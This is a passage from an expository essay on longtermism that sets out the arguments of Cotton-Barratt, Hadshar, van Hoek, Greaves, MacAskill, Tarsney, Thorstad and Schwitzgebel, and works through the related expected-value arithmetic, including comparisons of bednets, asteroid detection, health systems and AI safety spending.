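A critic in the comments agreed that long-term plans are brittle, but expected people to disagree about what it means to leave the world "as strong as possible". For example, two officials writing a 25-year plan might both want to leave the next planners in a good position, yet spend the same budget differently. One who cares mainly about people now alive might want more hospitals, while one who cares mainly about the distant future might want food reserves that could keep a small population alive after a catastrophe.

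### Partly and strictly longtermist societies

In a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar ask how a whole society might spend its budget. A strictly longtermist state would judge actions almost entirely by their expected effects on the far future, while a partly longtermist state would also weigh other concerns. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar think it implausible that a state and all its citizens would be strictly longtermist. It is easier to imagine a strictly longtermist state governing people with mixed views, or a society in which both the state and its citizens are partly longtermist.

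Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar argue that even a strict state would spend heavily on people alive today, because it would need public support to stay in power and healthy, educated and reasonably happy workers to do difficult research. They compare the state to a company that provides good food and offices because this raises profits. The state could leave much of this to markets, using taxes and subsidies where people's choices affected others.

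These reasons don't protect everyone. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar concede that a strictly longtermist state might not fund palliative care or long retirements, since neither makes people more productive. A partly longtermist society could pay for both because it also cares about dying and elderly people for their own sake. A state that helps people today only because the long term depends on the short term has no reason to help those whose welfare doesn't affect the future.

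Hadshar has since become less confident in the argument about productivity. In a comment on a forum reply to the chapter, she wrote that AI might make human work unnecessary, which would greatly weaken a strict state's reasons for looking after its citizens.

In *A Response to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar*, AJ van Hoek (2025) argues that the two were wrong to picture a budget divided between present and future people. In van Hoek's view, societies survive because people keep noticing problems, learning from them and making repairs. Most of this is ordinary work, such as keeping the electricity running and the clinics stocked. Van Hoek sees the far future as the continuation of this work, and concludes that a state that damages people's ability to correct errors cannot be serving the future.

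Van Hoek also describes how a strict state might do such damage without meaning to. Its officials can't find out for centuries whether they have helped the far future, so they choose targets they can measure now. They promote people who believe in the targets and sideline those who don't. Eventually, the numbers may be improving while nobody dares to report that the policy is failing.

The main example is Soviet central planning, where factories met tonnage targets by making heavy, useless products. Officials could count the tons every year and shoppers could see the empty shelves, so people had plenty of evidence that the system was failing, but they had no safe way to act on it. The example therefore supports protecting critics more than it supports avoiding distant goals.

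To prevent this, van Hoek suggests that projects should produce evidence within years or decades and be reversible where possible. Governments should try several approaches at once, review them at fixed intervals, and pay critics out of the budgets they criticise. Major commitments should need approval from several bodies with conflicting interests. A proposal that raises output on its chosen target but fails two or more of these tests counts as damaging.

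The tests are more useful as warning signs than as strict rules, because applying them strictly would exclude some sensible projects. Burying nuclear waste deep underground, for example, is hard to reverse, and nobody will know for centuries whether it has worked.

Van Hoek accepts partial longtermism within institutions of this kind. Cotton-Barratt replied that he basically agreed, and wished the chapter had said more about these dangers. So they disagree less about institutions than the reply suggests. But someone still has to decide how much to spend on these institutions. For example, a finance minister who accepts everything van Hoek says may have to choose between repairing a bridge and hiring more auditors.

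### The relay over 10,000 years

Handing on institutions is like a relay race in which one dropped baton can lose everything. There are 400 steps of 25 years in 10,000 years. If each step succeeds with a probability of 99%, and a single failure ends the race, the chance of finishing is:

0.99^400 ≈ 0.018, or about 2%

If each step succeeds with a probability of 99.9%, the chance is:

0.999^400 ≈ 0.67, or about 67%

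People living through any one step would hardly notice the difference, since the baton would almost certainly get through either way. Over 400 steps, the higher probability makes success about 37 times as likely, but only if it lasts. If the present generation raises the probability from 99% to 99.9% and it later falls back to 99%, the results are as follows.

| How long the improvement lasts | Chance that all 400 steps succeed |
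|---|---|
| No improvement | 1.80% |
| 1 step (25 years) | 1.81% |
| 10 steps (250 years) | 1.97% |
| 100 steps (2,500 years) | 4.44% |
| All 400 steps | 67.0% |

A reform that lapses after 25 years therefore adds less than two hundredths of a percentage point. Most institutional reforms last far less than 2,500 years, so the 67% is a poor basis for estimating the value of an ordinary one.

A short-lived improvement can still be worthwhile, depending on how reliable later generations are. Raising the probability of success from 99% to 99.9% in the first step alone adds about 0.9 to the expected number of successful steps if each later step has a 99% chance of success, and about 3 if each has a 99.9% chance. The generations' efforts are therefore complementary, because each has more to gain from handing on working institutions if the next is likely to do the same.

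The calculation also treats every failure as permanent. Extinction is permanent, but the collapse of institutions may not be. Suppose each step still has a 1% chance of failure, but people recover from nine failures in ten before the next step. The chance of permanent failure then falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing rises to 67%. If people kept this ability to recover for the whole 10,000 years, it would help as much as making every failure ten times rarer. This is a strong argument for error correction, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to make the ability last.

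No one knows the true probabilities, either. Someone who thinks every step has the same chance of success, equally likely to be 99% or 99.9%, should put the chance of finishing at about 34%, the average of the two results. Using the average probability of 99.45% for each step would give only 11%. The long-run chance therefore depends heavily on how likely it is that institutions are already very reliable.

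### Choosing and protecting institutions

Handing on working institutions is valuable only if the institutions are good, and people disagree about which ones are. Rawls allowed for some of this disagreement, since he thought either a democracy with widely held private property or a liberal form of socialism could satisfy his principles. But both would have to guarantee equal basic liberties, so someone who wants a religious state will not accept his standard. Ord's universal goods are less controversial, since nearly everyone can use knowledge and resources, but that includes people with terrible aims. For example, a civil service competent enough to vaccinate a whole country could also help a dictator find his opponents.

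Preserving institutions can also entrench injustice. If a society practises slavery, making it ten times less likely to change would be a disaster. Supporters of the relay view can reply that they want to hand on just institutions and the means of changing unjust ones. Rawls's duty is to create just institutions as well as uphold them, and van Hoek's regular reviews would give later people chances to change course.

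Rules that are easy to change are also easy to abuse. A simple majority that can amend the constitution to correct an old injustice can also amend it to abolish the next election. Rawls faced a related problem over saving for later generations. He thought a democratic majority could seriously wrong them, for example by doing irreversible damage, but he denied that a government may override the electorate. He thought citizens could resist through civil disobedience, and even that officials might sometimes try to get round the public's decision. Error correction therefore needs people who are willing to object as well as formal rules.

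A more practical worry is that governments already spend enormous sums on institutions such as schools, courts and hospitals, so another million pounds from a donor may change very little. Supporters can answer that some parts of this work get much less attention. For example, *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* reports that Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people start charities, ranked better government planning for risks such as pandemics very highly when it was looking for near-term policy projects. This is one person's account.

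The relay view may also be better advice for governments than for donors. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, argue that the usual reasons for longtermism may hold up better for institutions than for individual people. Greaves and Tarsney are more cautious, and treat efforts to improve institutions and values as part of an expansive longtermism that goes beyond what the standard arguments establish. A donor can leave schools and courts to others and fund something more neglected, but a parliament has less freedom to do this because nobody else has the authority to repair its laws if it neglects them.

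## The view that long-term effects should set priorities

A parliament choosing between courts and clinics could start by asking which does more for people living over a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill think that societies and individual donors should decide how to spend their money in roughly this way. Their case is largely arithmetic. They estimate the most good that money can do in the near term, then look for a way of spending it that can be expected to do far more good in the long term. If there is one, long-term effects largely determine which options are best.

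### The benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill define strong longtermism in two clauses. The first is that, in the most important decisions, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the long term. The second is that these options also do much more good in the long term than in the near term. Both clauses are about expected value, given the evidence people have when they choose. Greaves and MacAskill derive them from a condition they call the benefit ratio, which holds if the highest long-term benefits available without net near-term harm are many times as large as the highest near-term benefits available.

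Suppose the ratio is 10. The budget can do at most 10 units of near-term good, and some option does 100 units of long-term good without net near-term harm. The best option overall must therefore be worth at least 100 units. If "near-best" means achieving at least 90% of the maximum, every near-best option must be worth at least 90. At most 10 of those units can be near-term, so at least 80 must be long-term. Every near-best option therefore achieves at least 80% of the 100 units of long-term good on offer, which gives the first clause, and does at least eight times as much good in the long term as in the near term, which gives the second.

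Taking 10 from 90 to get 80 relies on the separability in value that Greaves and MacAskill assume.

The long term's dependence on the near term first matters in the phrase "without net near-term harm". Suppose the options also included a ruthless policy that would do 400 units of long-term good and 500 units of near-term harm. It would be the best option for the long term, but nobody should choose it because it would be worth minus 100 overall. The option worth 100 would still be the best overall, but it would achieve only a quarter of the available long-term good, so the first clause would fail. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove that clause only for a set of options that do no net near-term harm, a restriction they consider innocuous.

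The restriction doesn't make it wrong to harm people now. If the ruthless policy did only 50 units of near-term harm, its total value would be 350 and simple addition would favour it. Greaves and MacAskill reject atrocities on other grounds, arguing that some moral constraints may be close to absolute and that there is almost always a less brutal way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. This partly answers Singer's worry about leaders who justify crimes by appealing to a glorious future, though such leaders have usually denied that there was a less brutal way.

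Greaves and MacAskill also use "harm" in a narrow sense in the proof, because they compare each option with wasting the money. By this standard, a government that moves $4,000 from malaria nets to asteroid detection does no net near-term harm, even if one more person dies of malaria as a result. Someone who thinks the living have a prior claim on the money may find that hard to accept. But a different baseline would not change which option has the higher total, because the lost life counts against asteroid detection whichever baseline is used.

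Greaves and MacAskill add a moral premise to get from what is best to what people ought to do. Thornley explains the premise in *Summary*, a short guide to their paper: if some actions have much better effects than all the others, require relatively little personal sacrifice and break no serious moral constraint, people should perform one of them. Greaves and MacAskill compare this to fighting in a just war or voting, where people can have a duty to act even though the expected benefit to any one person is tiny. They concede that these cases may differ from the choice between near-term and long-term spending, because a soldier or voter doesn't pass up a chance to save many identified people.

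### Bednets and health systems

Greaves and MacAskill use their figure for bednets, 0.025 lives saved per $100, as a rough upper limit for the near-term side of the ratio. More speculative projects might do better, but they think the argument would hold even with a much larger figure. They need only one good example for the long-term side.

One of Greaves and Tarsney's examples is stronger health systems, which could detect a new pandemic early wherever it began. The project they describe would bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to the minimum that international regulations require, which more than half of countries did not meet. They take the figures from a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie.

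Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that a pandemic causes human extinction in the next hundred years at about 1 in 22,000. They assume that spending $250 billion would cut this risk by 1%, which is a reduction of about 1 in 2.2 million. There are 2.5 billion lots of $100 in $250 billion, so each $100 reduces the risk by

1 ÷ (2.2 million × 2.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10^−16

Multiplying this by the expected number of future people gives the expected number of extra lives. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 people, or a trillion trillion. On that estimate, each $100 produces about 180 million extra lives in expectation, which they round to 200 million. The rounded figure is about 8 billion times the near-term benefit of spending $100 on bednets.

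Hardly any of these lives belong to people alive today. Preventing human extinction would save all 8 billion of them, but $100 reduces the risk so little that it saves only about 0.0000015 of their lives in expectation. A pandemic that killed everyone would be the worst near-term event, and all the work of preventing it would also happen in the near term. Greaves and MacAskill still count preventing it as long-term work, because they classify benefits by when people receive them. Their estimate leaves out the patients whom better clinics would treat in years without a pandemic.

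### How much depends on the size of the future

The figure of 10^24 future people is an average over possible futures of very different sizes, and the largest ones, which extend beyond Earth, dominate it. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could contain 10^36 people over its lifetime, even without conscious computers. Someone who gives such a civilisation a one in a trillion chance, and is sure that humanity will otherwise die out tomorrow, should still expect 10^24 future people on average.

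Greaves and MacAskill understand why readers might distrust this, so they repeat their calculations with two smaller numbers, a low estimate of 10^18 and a restricted estimate of 10^14, or a hundred trillion. The restricted estimate corresponds to 10 billion people per century for a million years, all on Earth. Thornley reaches the same figure from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years.

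The table gives the expected lives saved or added per $100. The bednet row counts only near-term benefits, and the others count only long-term ones.

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future people | 10^18 future people | 10^14 future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems | 200 million | 200 | 0.018 |
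| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, health systems produce slightly fewer lives than bednets. The two are equal at about 1.4 × 10^14 future people, and a benefit ratio of 10 requires ten times that number. So even a million years of civilisation at roughly today's population isn't enough for this example to work. It needs a longer or more populous future, or at least a reasonable chance of one.

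The expected length of the future depends partly on how dangerous later centuries will be. If humanity always faced a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, it would survive another 1,000 years on average. At 10 billion people per century, that makes 10^11 future people, and $100 spent on health systems would add only about 0.00002 lives. Thorstad has disputed whether the expected number of future people is very large, but in *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson finds a reply by Chappell persuasive.

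Greaves and MacAskill's main argument for readers who accept only the restricted estimate of 10^14 future people is in the last row of the table. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, well below typical expert estimates of 1–10%. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least one-hundredth of that risk. This would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, or by one in a trillion for each $100. Each $100 would then save 100 future lives on average, about 4,000 times as many as the same amount spent on bednets saves in the near term.

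This example does well in the table partly because its inputs are so favourable, and Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for them. If the chance of catastrophe were only 0.001%, and $1 billion prevented only 0.001% of such catastrophes, the estimate would fall from 100 lives to 0.001, well below the figure for bednets. They call this combination of numbers unreasonable but acknowledge others disagree.

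AI also matters to their reply to the objection that it is fanatical to chase tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. They point out that people sensibly wear helmets on a 35-mile bicycle ride, where the chance of dying is about one in a million. Spending $1 billion on AI has a better chance than that of preventing a catastrophe. But spending $250 billion on health systems has only a 1 in 2.2 million chance, and by Thornley's account, spending $1.2 billion on asteroid detection has a 1 in 300 billion chance. So a reader who doubts that the future will be enormous, or who refuses to act on probabilities below one in a million, has to rely on the AI example, which has the least evidence behind it.

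Greaves and MacAskill also reply that even if no known project beats bednets, a society could pay for research to find one, or save its money until one appears. To defeat their argument by saying that nobody can affect the long term, a critic would have to show that nothing works now and that research is almost certain never to find anything that does. That is hard to show, but research only helps if people can learn which projects work, and this is harder because long-term effects are difficult to predict.

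### What if bednets are best for the long term?

The bednet figure leaves out the long-term effects of saving children's lives. Including them could undermine Greaves and MacAskill's advice about which projects to fund, but not their claim that long-term effects matter most. If the missing effects made bednets the best long-term project available, bednets would be the best use of the money mainly because of their effects on people centuries from now.

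Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, show how large the missing effects could be. In the economic models they discuss, the number of children people have may depend on wages and wealth, but not on how many other people exist. If a donor saves a life and also adds one person's share of tools, buildings and other capital, average wages and wealth stay the same. People keep having as many children as before, so the population stays larger by the same proportion for ever.

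They put the cost at about $5,000 for the bednets and $40,000 for the capital. At $45,000 per life, $100 saves about 0.0022 lives in a world of 8 billion people. If the whole future grows in proportion, and its expected size is 10^24, the long-term gain is

0.0022 × 10^24 ÷ (8 × 10^9) ≈ 275 billion lives

This is more than a thousand times the figure for health systems. With only 10^14 future people, the gain is still about 27 lives.

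Alexandrie and Eden use this scheme to argue that work on preventing extinction may not be uniquely valuable. They don't recommend the scheme or take the figure literally. The model would have to hold indefinitely, and the transfer of capital might be politically impractical. If natural resources limit the population, as Malthus thought, people would have fewer surviving children until the extra numbers disappeared. Putting extinction first assumes that the population would at least partly recover from a smaller catastrophe, as Alexandrie explains in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025), where contributors to *Essays on Longtermism* introduce their chapters. If a plague killed a tenth of humanity and the population never recovered, the plague would also remove a tenth of all future people.

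### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and MacAskill's calculations are about the next $100 spent, given what the world already spends. They say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney take up this question and distinguish a minimal longtermism, which they think the standard argument supports, from an expansive longtermism, which goes much further.

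Minimal longtermism says that certain donors, policymakers and people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources towards existential risks from technology, such as engineered viruses and advanced AI. This may require redirecting less than 2% of world output, and beyond that point further spending might do more good in the near term. Most other decisions could stay as they are, and there might be no other good way to improve the long term.

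Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many different ways to greatly improve the long term, and that long-term effects largely determine which option is better in nearly every decision. On this view, that would probably remain true for decades, even if more than half of world output already went to long-term projects. Greaves and Tarsney think the view may be right, but they consider the arguments for it much more speculative.

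They use a simple model to show how widely the right amount of spending can vary. It divides world output between consumption and reducing existential risk, and assumes that doubling the spending on either halves the value of the next dollar. Risk reduction starts at 0.001% of output. Suppose the next dollar spent on it does ten times as much good as giving that dollar to someone living on $500 a year. Risk spending could then grow tenfold, to 0.01% of output, before a dollar did equal good in either use. If everyone in the world lived on $500 a year, consumption would total about 4% of output, or 400 times that level of risk spending. The best division of all output keeps this 400 to 1 ratio, so about 0.25% should go to risk reduction.

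If the next pound spent on risk reduction does 10,000 times as much good, the best share by the same reasoning is about 71%. That would leave each person roughly $3,600 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney report that some longtermists believe the advantage is ten to one or less, while others believe it is 10,000 to one or more. Both writers think the evidence is compatible with either estimate.

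The main estimate for health systems implies a far more extreme answer. An advantage of 8 billion to one would leave each person less than a cent a year, and everyone would starve. This result is possible because the model treats consumption and risk reduction as separate sources of value, although only living people can run a laboratory or track an asteroid. So the dependence claim sets a limit on long-term spending, and an important one if the stakes are as high as Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate suggests. But current budgets are far from that limit, so it is little help in deciding how to spend the next pound.

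Greaves and Tarsney imagine two societies that spend heavily on the long term. In the first, nearly everyone works on preventing catastrophes, there is little healthcare or entertainment, and a few farmers grow just enough rice and beans to keep everyone alive. In the second, good projects in specialised safety work soon run out, and the best remaining ways to reduce risk are good government, a healthy economy and a free and well-educated population, which people would want anyway. Greaves and Tarsney find the first society somewhat less plausible because its people would probably burn out or rebel.

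If the second picture is right, a longtermist government would have many of the same aims as one that cared only about the near term. It might still spend its money differently, because aims with large near-term benefits already get a lot of attention. Greaves and Tarsney think long-range forecasting and health systems in poor countries are exceptions that are still neglected or short of money.

### The many levers argument

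Minimal longtermism leaves most everyday decisions alone because the people making them can't spend the money on preventing catastrophes. A transport minister who tried to give the road budget to AI researchers would soon find the courts in the way. The many levers argument, which Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves and Tarsney, tries to show that long-term effects matter in these decisions as well. It has three steps:

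1. Many present conditions make at least a small difference to the expected value of the far future. They include economic growth, population, education, habits of tolerance and the relative power of different countries.
2. Nearly every choice affects at least one of these conditions a little.
3. The future is so vast that a small effect on a condition with a small effect on the future can still outweigh everything at stake in the near term.

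Even the choice of breakfast could have long-term effects through economic growth. An expensive breakfast leaves less money to save, which slightly reduces expected growth, while a nutritious one may help people work better and slightly increase it.

People who defend near-term work by saying that the long term depends on present conditions have already accepted much of the first step in the argument for longtermism. If schools matter because they shape the next thousand years, then their effects over that period, or over the ten thousand years after it, may also be the main reason to prefer one school policy to another. A broad dependence claim, which people often use to defend near-term priorities, can therefore support the most demanding kind of longtermism. Someone could avoid this conclusion by holding that civilisation needs schools to function but that small changes in their quality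 make no difference a thousand years later. However, that would also weaken the long-term case for improving schools.

The third step depends heavily on the size of the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better breakfast reduces the chance of extinction by 10^−22. If there will be 10^24 future people, that reduction is worth 100 lives, far more than any pleasure in the meal. If there will be only 10^14, it is worth a hundred-millionth of a life, or about twenty seconds of a seventy-year life, and choosing breakfast by taste might be more sensible.

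Greaves and Tarsney call the argument suggestive but inconclusive, because nobody knows how to assign the numbers it needs. Even if its conclusion is true, it may not help people make decisions. They think the reasons for and against faster growth probably don't cancel out exactly, so faster growth is either good or bad for the long term. But someone who doesn't know which can't use this to make everyday choices, such as whether to eat toast or cereal.

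They also advise caution about such estimates, because perhaps people should begin by assuming that any particular choice has only an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects. If the evidence that a choice matters more is vague and easy to get wrong, people should move only slightly from that assumption. Careful research on preventing pandemics might justify a larger change of mind than a series of guesses about how someone's choice of breakfast could affect the fate of civilisation.

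## The view that near-term effects should usually decide

Thorstad thinks that near-term effects should settle most decisions, as they do when someone chooses breakfast by taste. He argues that people can rarely expect a choice to do so much good in the distant future that its near-term effects stop mattering. This is a claim about probabilities, and it doesn't require anyone to value future people less. Some longtermists disagree. Beckstead applies longtermism to choices within global health, and Cotton-Barratt applies it even to choosing what to talk about at dinner.

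### Swamping options

Thorstad calls an option a swamping option if its expected long-term benefits are larger than the expected near-term effects, good or bad, of any option. In symbols, option o is a swamping option if

E[ΔL of option o] > the largest |E[ΔS]| of any option

where E means expected value, and ΔL and ΔS are the changes in long-term and near-term value compared with, say, doing nothing.

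Suppose a city can build either a clinic that does 10 units of near-term good or a flood barrier that does 2 units of near-term good and 50 of long-term good. The barrier is a swamping option because its 50 units of long-term good exceed the clinic's 10 units of near-term good. If the barrier did only 9 units of long-term good, it would not be a swamping option, although it would still do more good overall, by 11 units to 10.

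Thorstad sets aside cases like the last one. He focuses on swamping options because the main arguments for longtermism rely on them, and because only very large benefits could plausibly override people's ordinary duties. If he is right that swamping options are rare, long-term effects seldom overwhelm everything else, but they could still decide a close choice.

### Why such options may be rare

An option's expected long-term value depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the possible effects get larger. Suppose a project has a one in a million chance of saving a million future lives, a one in ten million chance of saving ten million, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total keeps growing as the list gets longer. If the probability instead falls a hundredfold each time the effect grows tenfold, they add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total never exceeds about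 1.1 expected lives.

Thorstad calls this faster fall "rapid diminution" and thinks most options show it. For example, if an option's possible long-term effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance that it saves more than 50 is below one in a million. His main evidence is a group of historical studies in which the effects of even very large events often faded.

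Nobody can observe these probabilities, so it is hard to be sure they fall this fast, and even a minute chance of saving an enormous future can dominate the total. Thorstad accepts that some actions have a real chance of making large and lasting differences, so he doesn't rely on rapid diminution alone.

He also argues that good and bad possibilities often wash out, meaning they largely cancel in expected value calculations. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, but might equally kill her chief opponent. Someone who knows nothing about an option's long-term value should think gains and losses of any given size equally likely, and weak evidence shouldn't move them far from that view. The Roman destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better.

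Thorstad borrows a formula from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson to show how far a forecast should move someone who starts from an estimate of zero:

D = 1 ÷ (1 + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

The prior variance measures how widely the person expects the true effects to vary before seeing the forecast. The noise variance measures how far forecasts tend to stray from the truth. The new estimate is D times the forecast. If the two variances are equal, D is a half. If the noise variance is 99 times the prior variance, D is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.01, so the new estimate is only 1% of the forecast.

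This can reverse a decision. Suppose one project does 3 units of near-term good and has a forecast long-term benefit of 500, while another does 10 units of near-term good and has no forecast long-term effect. At face value, the first project is better, with a total of 503 against 10. With D at 0.01, its long-term benefit shrinks to 5 and its total to 8, so the second project is better.

But even after a hundredfold reduction, the largest longtermist estimates far exceed near-term ones. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate for health systems was 200 million extra lives per $100, and 1% of that is still 2 million. D would have to be about one in 8 billion to reduce the original estimate to the 0.025 lives that $100 saves through bednets. A smaller prior variance makes D smaller, so D could be that low, but only for someone who initially thought effects of that size extraordinarily unlikely.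 When forecasts are astronomical, the washing-out argument therefore also depends on rapid diminution.

Thorstad gives several reasons to think long-term forecasts are noisy. In a talk on an earlier version of his argument, he described asking a research assistant to find good reviews of past predictions. The assistant found a couple of dozen forecasts covering 20 or 30 years, with mixed results, but no credible reviews of forecasts covering a century or more outside a few scientific fields. Economists and risk analysts mostly refuse to forecast that far ahead. Value is also harder to predict than a single quantity like malaria deaths, because it depends on health, population, wealth, government and much else.

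Thorstad's remaining argument concerns the options people know about. He imagines someone fleeing attackers down an alley, who could turn left, turn right or stop and fight. They could also break a weak pipe and spray the attackers with steam, but this hasn't occurred to them. Many decision theorists would say that this person does nothing wrong by leaving the pipe alone, because people can only choose among options they are aware of.

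The number of options matters because one swamping option may be enough to make long-term effects decisive. If one option in 10,000 is a swamping option, a choice among a million options will almost certainly include one, but a choice among a dozen has only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Greaves and MacAskill's suggestion of funding research would help if the missing options were easy to find. Thorstad accepts this where a few hours of reading could fill the gap, but he is mainly concerned with options that are much harder to discover.

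### The asteroid survey and childhood blindness

In the early 1990s, the United States Congress had to decide whether to fund the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects that track asteroids and comets. The projects have since mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, for about $70 million. Thorstad grants that long-term effects may have outweighed near-term effects in this decision.

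His estimate assumes that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years, and that if one arrived undetected in the next century, the chance of human extinction would be one in a million. On the lowest estimate he cites, there will be 10^13 future people. He concludes that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars for the best near-term charities.

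His own inputs give a much higher cost, however:

10^13 × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1,700 lives

Dividing $70 million by this gives about $42,000 per life. The $7 figure seems to leave out the 1 in 6,000 chance of an impact. The calculation also assumes that a warning would always prevent extinction. If it worked only one time in a thousand, a possibility Thorstad considers, the cost would rise to $42 million per life. The survey would then do better than bednets only if there were more than about 10^17 future people. With 10^24, it would still cost less than a tenth of a cent per life. So even Thorstad's best case for longtermism depends on there being many future people, though far fewer than many longtermists expect.

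Whatever the right figure is, the survey avoids most of his objections. Once humanity has escaped extinction, it could survive for a very long time. Scientists have evidence from past impacts, and astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction. To know whether preventing extinction is good, people only have to answer one hard question, whether humanity's continued existence is good. Congress also knew that the option existed.

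Preventing childhood blindness is very different. A child who keeps her sight may earn more and slightly speed up her country's development, and Beckstead has suggested that such long-term benefits may be worth more than the benefit to the child herself. Thorstad thinks this is false for most children. One person rarely changes the distant future, and any change she does make could be for the worse.

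He accepts that there might be seventeen children whose treatment on particular days would greatly improve the world's long-term course. But a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding them. She is choosing among perhaps half a dozen charities, and the children's sight is probably what matters in that choice.

In the talk, Thorstad said that finding asteroids affects the long term mainly by changing the chance of extinction, so an analyst can concentrate on that. By contrast, he said, a health programme such as deworming affects the long term in many ways, some of which may be harmful.

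Other efforts to prevent extinction fall somewhere between these cases. There is much less evidence about engineered pandemics or advanced AI than about asteroids, and attempts to help can backfire. Thorstad mentions that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, put at least $30 million into the AI company OpenAI, hoping to make the industry more careful. The money may instead have helped pay for dangerous systems.

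Thorstad said in the talk that nothing in his argument affected donors who were free to support any cause, but in the later paper he doubts that many of the projects longtermists recommend to them are swamping options. He told Pierson and Gibert in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, that preventing pandemics is clearly worthwhile, but that preventing malaria might be worth more once people stop relying on large claims about extinction.

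### A limit on how far ahead people can plan

Thorstad judges each decision separately, but some philosophers think there is a date beyond which no one should plan. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that nobody can justifiably believe that anything people can do now will have a non-negligible positive influence a billion or more years from now.

One of his arguments is that if there is any chance that an action has infinitely many good and bad effects, its total expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. The finite benefits people can foresee then make no difference to the total. A longtermist could avoid this by ignoring everything after some very distant date, but would then have to explain why the cut-off shouldn't come sooner.

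Schwitzgebel also thinks people are clueless about which actions would help over such a long period. To show how easy it is to invent a long-term case for nuclear war, he supposes that a war has a 5% chance of destroying humanity, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years then rises from 13.3% to 14.0%. He thinks longtermists' own stories about the next billion years are no better supported. This is a fair warning about estimates that rest on guesswork, though the case for the asteroid survey at least starts from observed impacts.

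Even a donor who guessed correctly what would help should expect the benefit to disappear. Suppose that each century there is a 50% chance that later events undo the donor's achievement or make it redundant. The chance that it still matters is about one in a thousand after ten centuries, and less than one in 10^1,000,000 after a billion years.

*Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), a reply to an earlier version of Schwitzgebel's case, quotes a similar argument about survival and finds his objections interesting but unpersuasive. According to that argument, if humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction per century, it has practically no chance of lasting a million years. One weakness of the argument is that it depends on the risk staying high. If there is even a one in a thousand chance that the risk soon falls almost to zero, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is also about one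 in a thousand, which is enough to make the expected future very large.

Schwitzgebel's limit is also far too distant to settle most disputes about priorities. He is willing to plan, cautiously, for the next thousand years, and *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* quotes him as accepting much of Ord's practical advice about extinction. Ignoring everything after those thousand years would leave about 10^11 future people. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, that is far too few for spending on health systems to do better than bednets, but $100 spent on AI safety would still save about 0.1 lives, four times as many as the same amount spent on bednets.

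### The unknown effects of near-term work

A donor who chooses bednets because the far future is unpredictable will still change the far future. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves begins with the much smaller example of helping an old woman across the road. This slightly delays both people, who then delay others. Eventually someone conceives a child at a different moment, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of the help. These effects spread over time instead of fading.

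An act's unforeseeable effects probably don't cancel out in fact. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be worth plus or minus one, the total will typically be about plus or minus 80. That could easily outweigh the good of helping one person across a road. But nobody has any reason to expect the total to be positive rather than negative. For every story in which helping the person leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. The expected value of these effects is therefore zero, and the choice depends on the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

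Greaves is much more worried about complex cluelessness, where people have specific reasons to think one option's later effects will be better than another's, different reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is bednets. A child saved by a net may later have children, but parents also tend to have fewer children when fewer children die. Even if donors knew how nets affected population size, they would still have to work out whether a larger population was good or bad. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care.

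Better analysis helps only a little. In a 2020 talk, Greaves described how GiveWell had improved its bednet calculations, which in 2012 mostly counted deaths of children under five. By 2020 they also included stillbirths, non-fatal illness and mosquitoes' growing resistance to insecticide, but not effects on population many generations later. Greaves thinks the missing effects are probably larger than the measured ones, even in expectation, because a saved child gains about 60 years of life while changes in population could affect thousands of generations.

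This is a serious problem for the view that near-term effects should decide, because its defenders object that long-term projects rely on guesses. If Greaves is right, the case for bednets also relies on a guess that the unmeasured effects don't matter. She compares ignoring those effects to looking only under a lamppost because it is too dark to see anywhere else. She tentatively prefers to fund work aimed directly at the long term, such as preventing extinction, where she thinks people have a better idea of whether they are helping.

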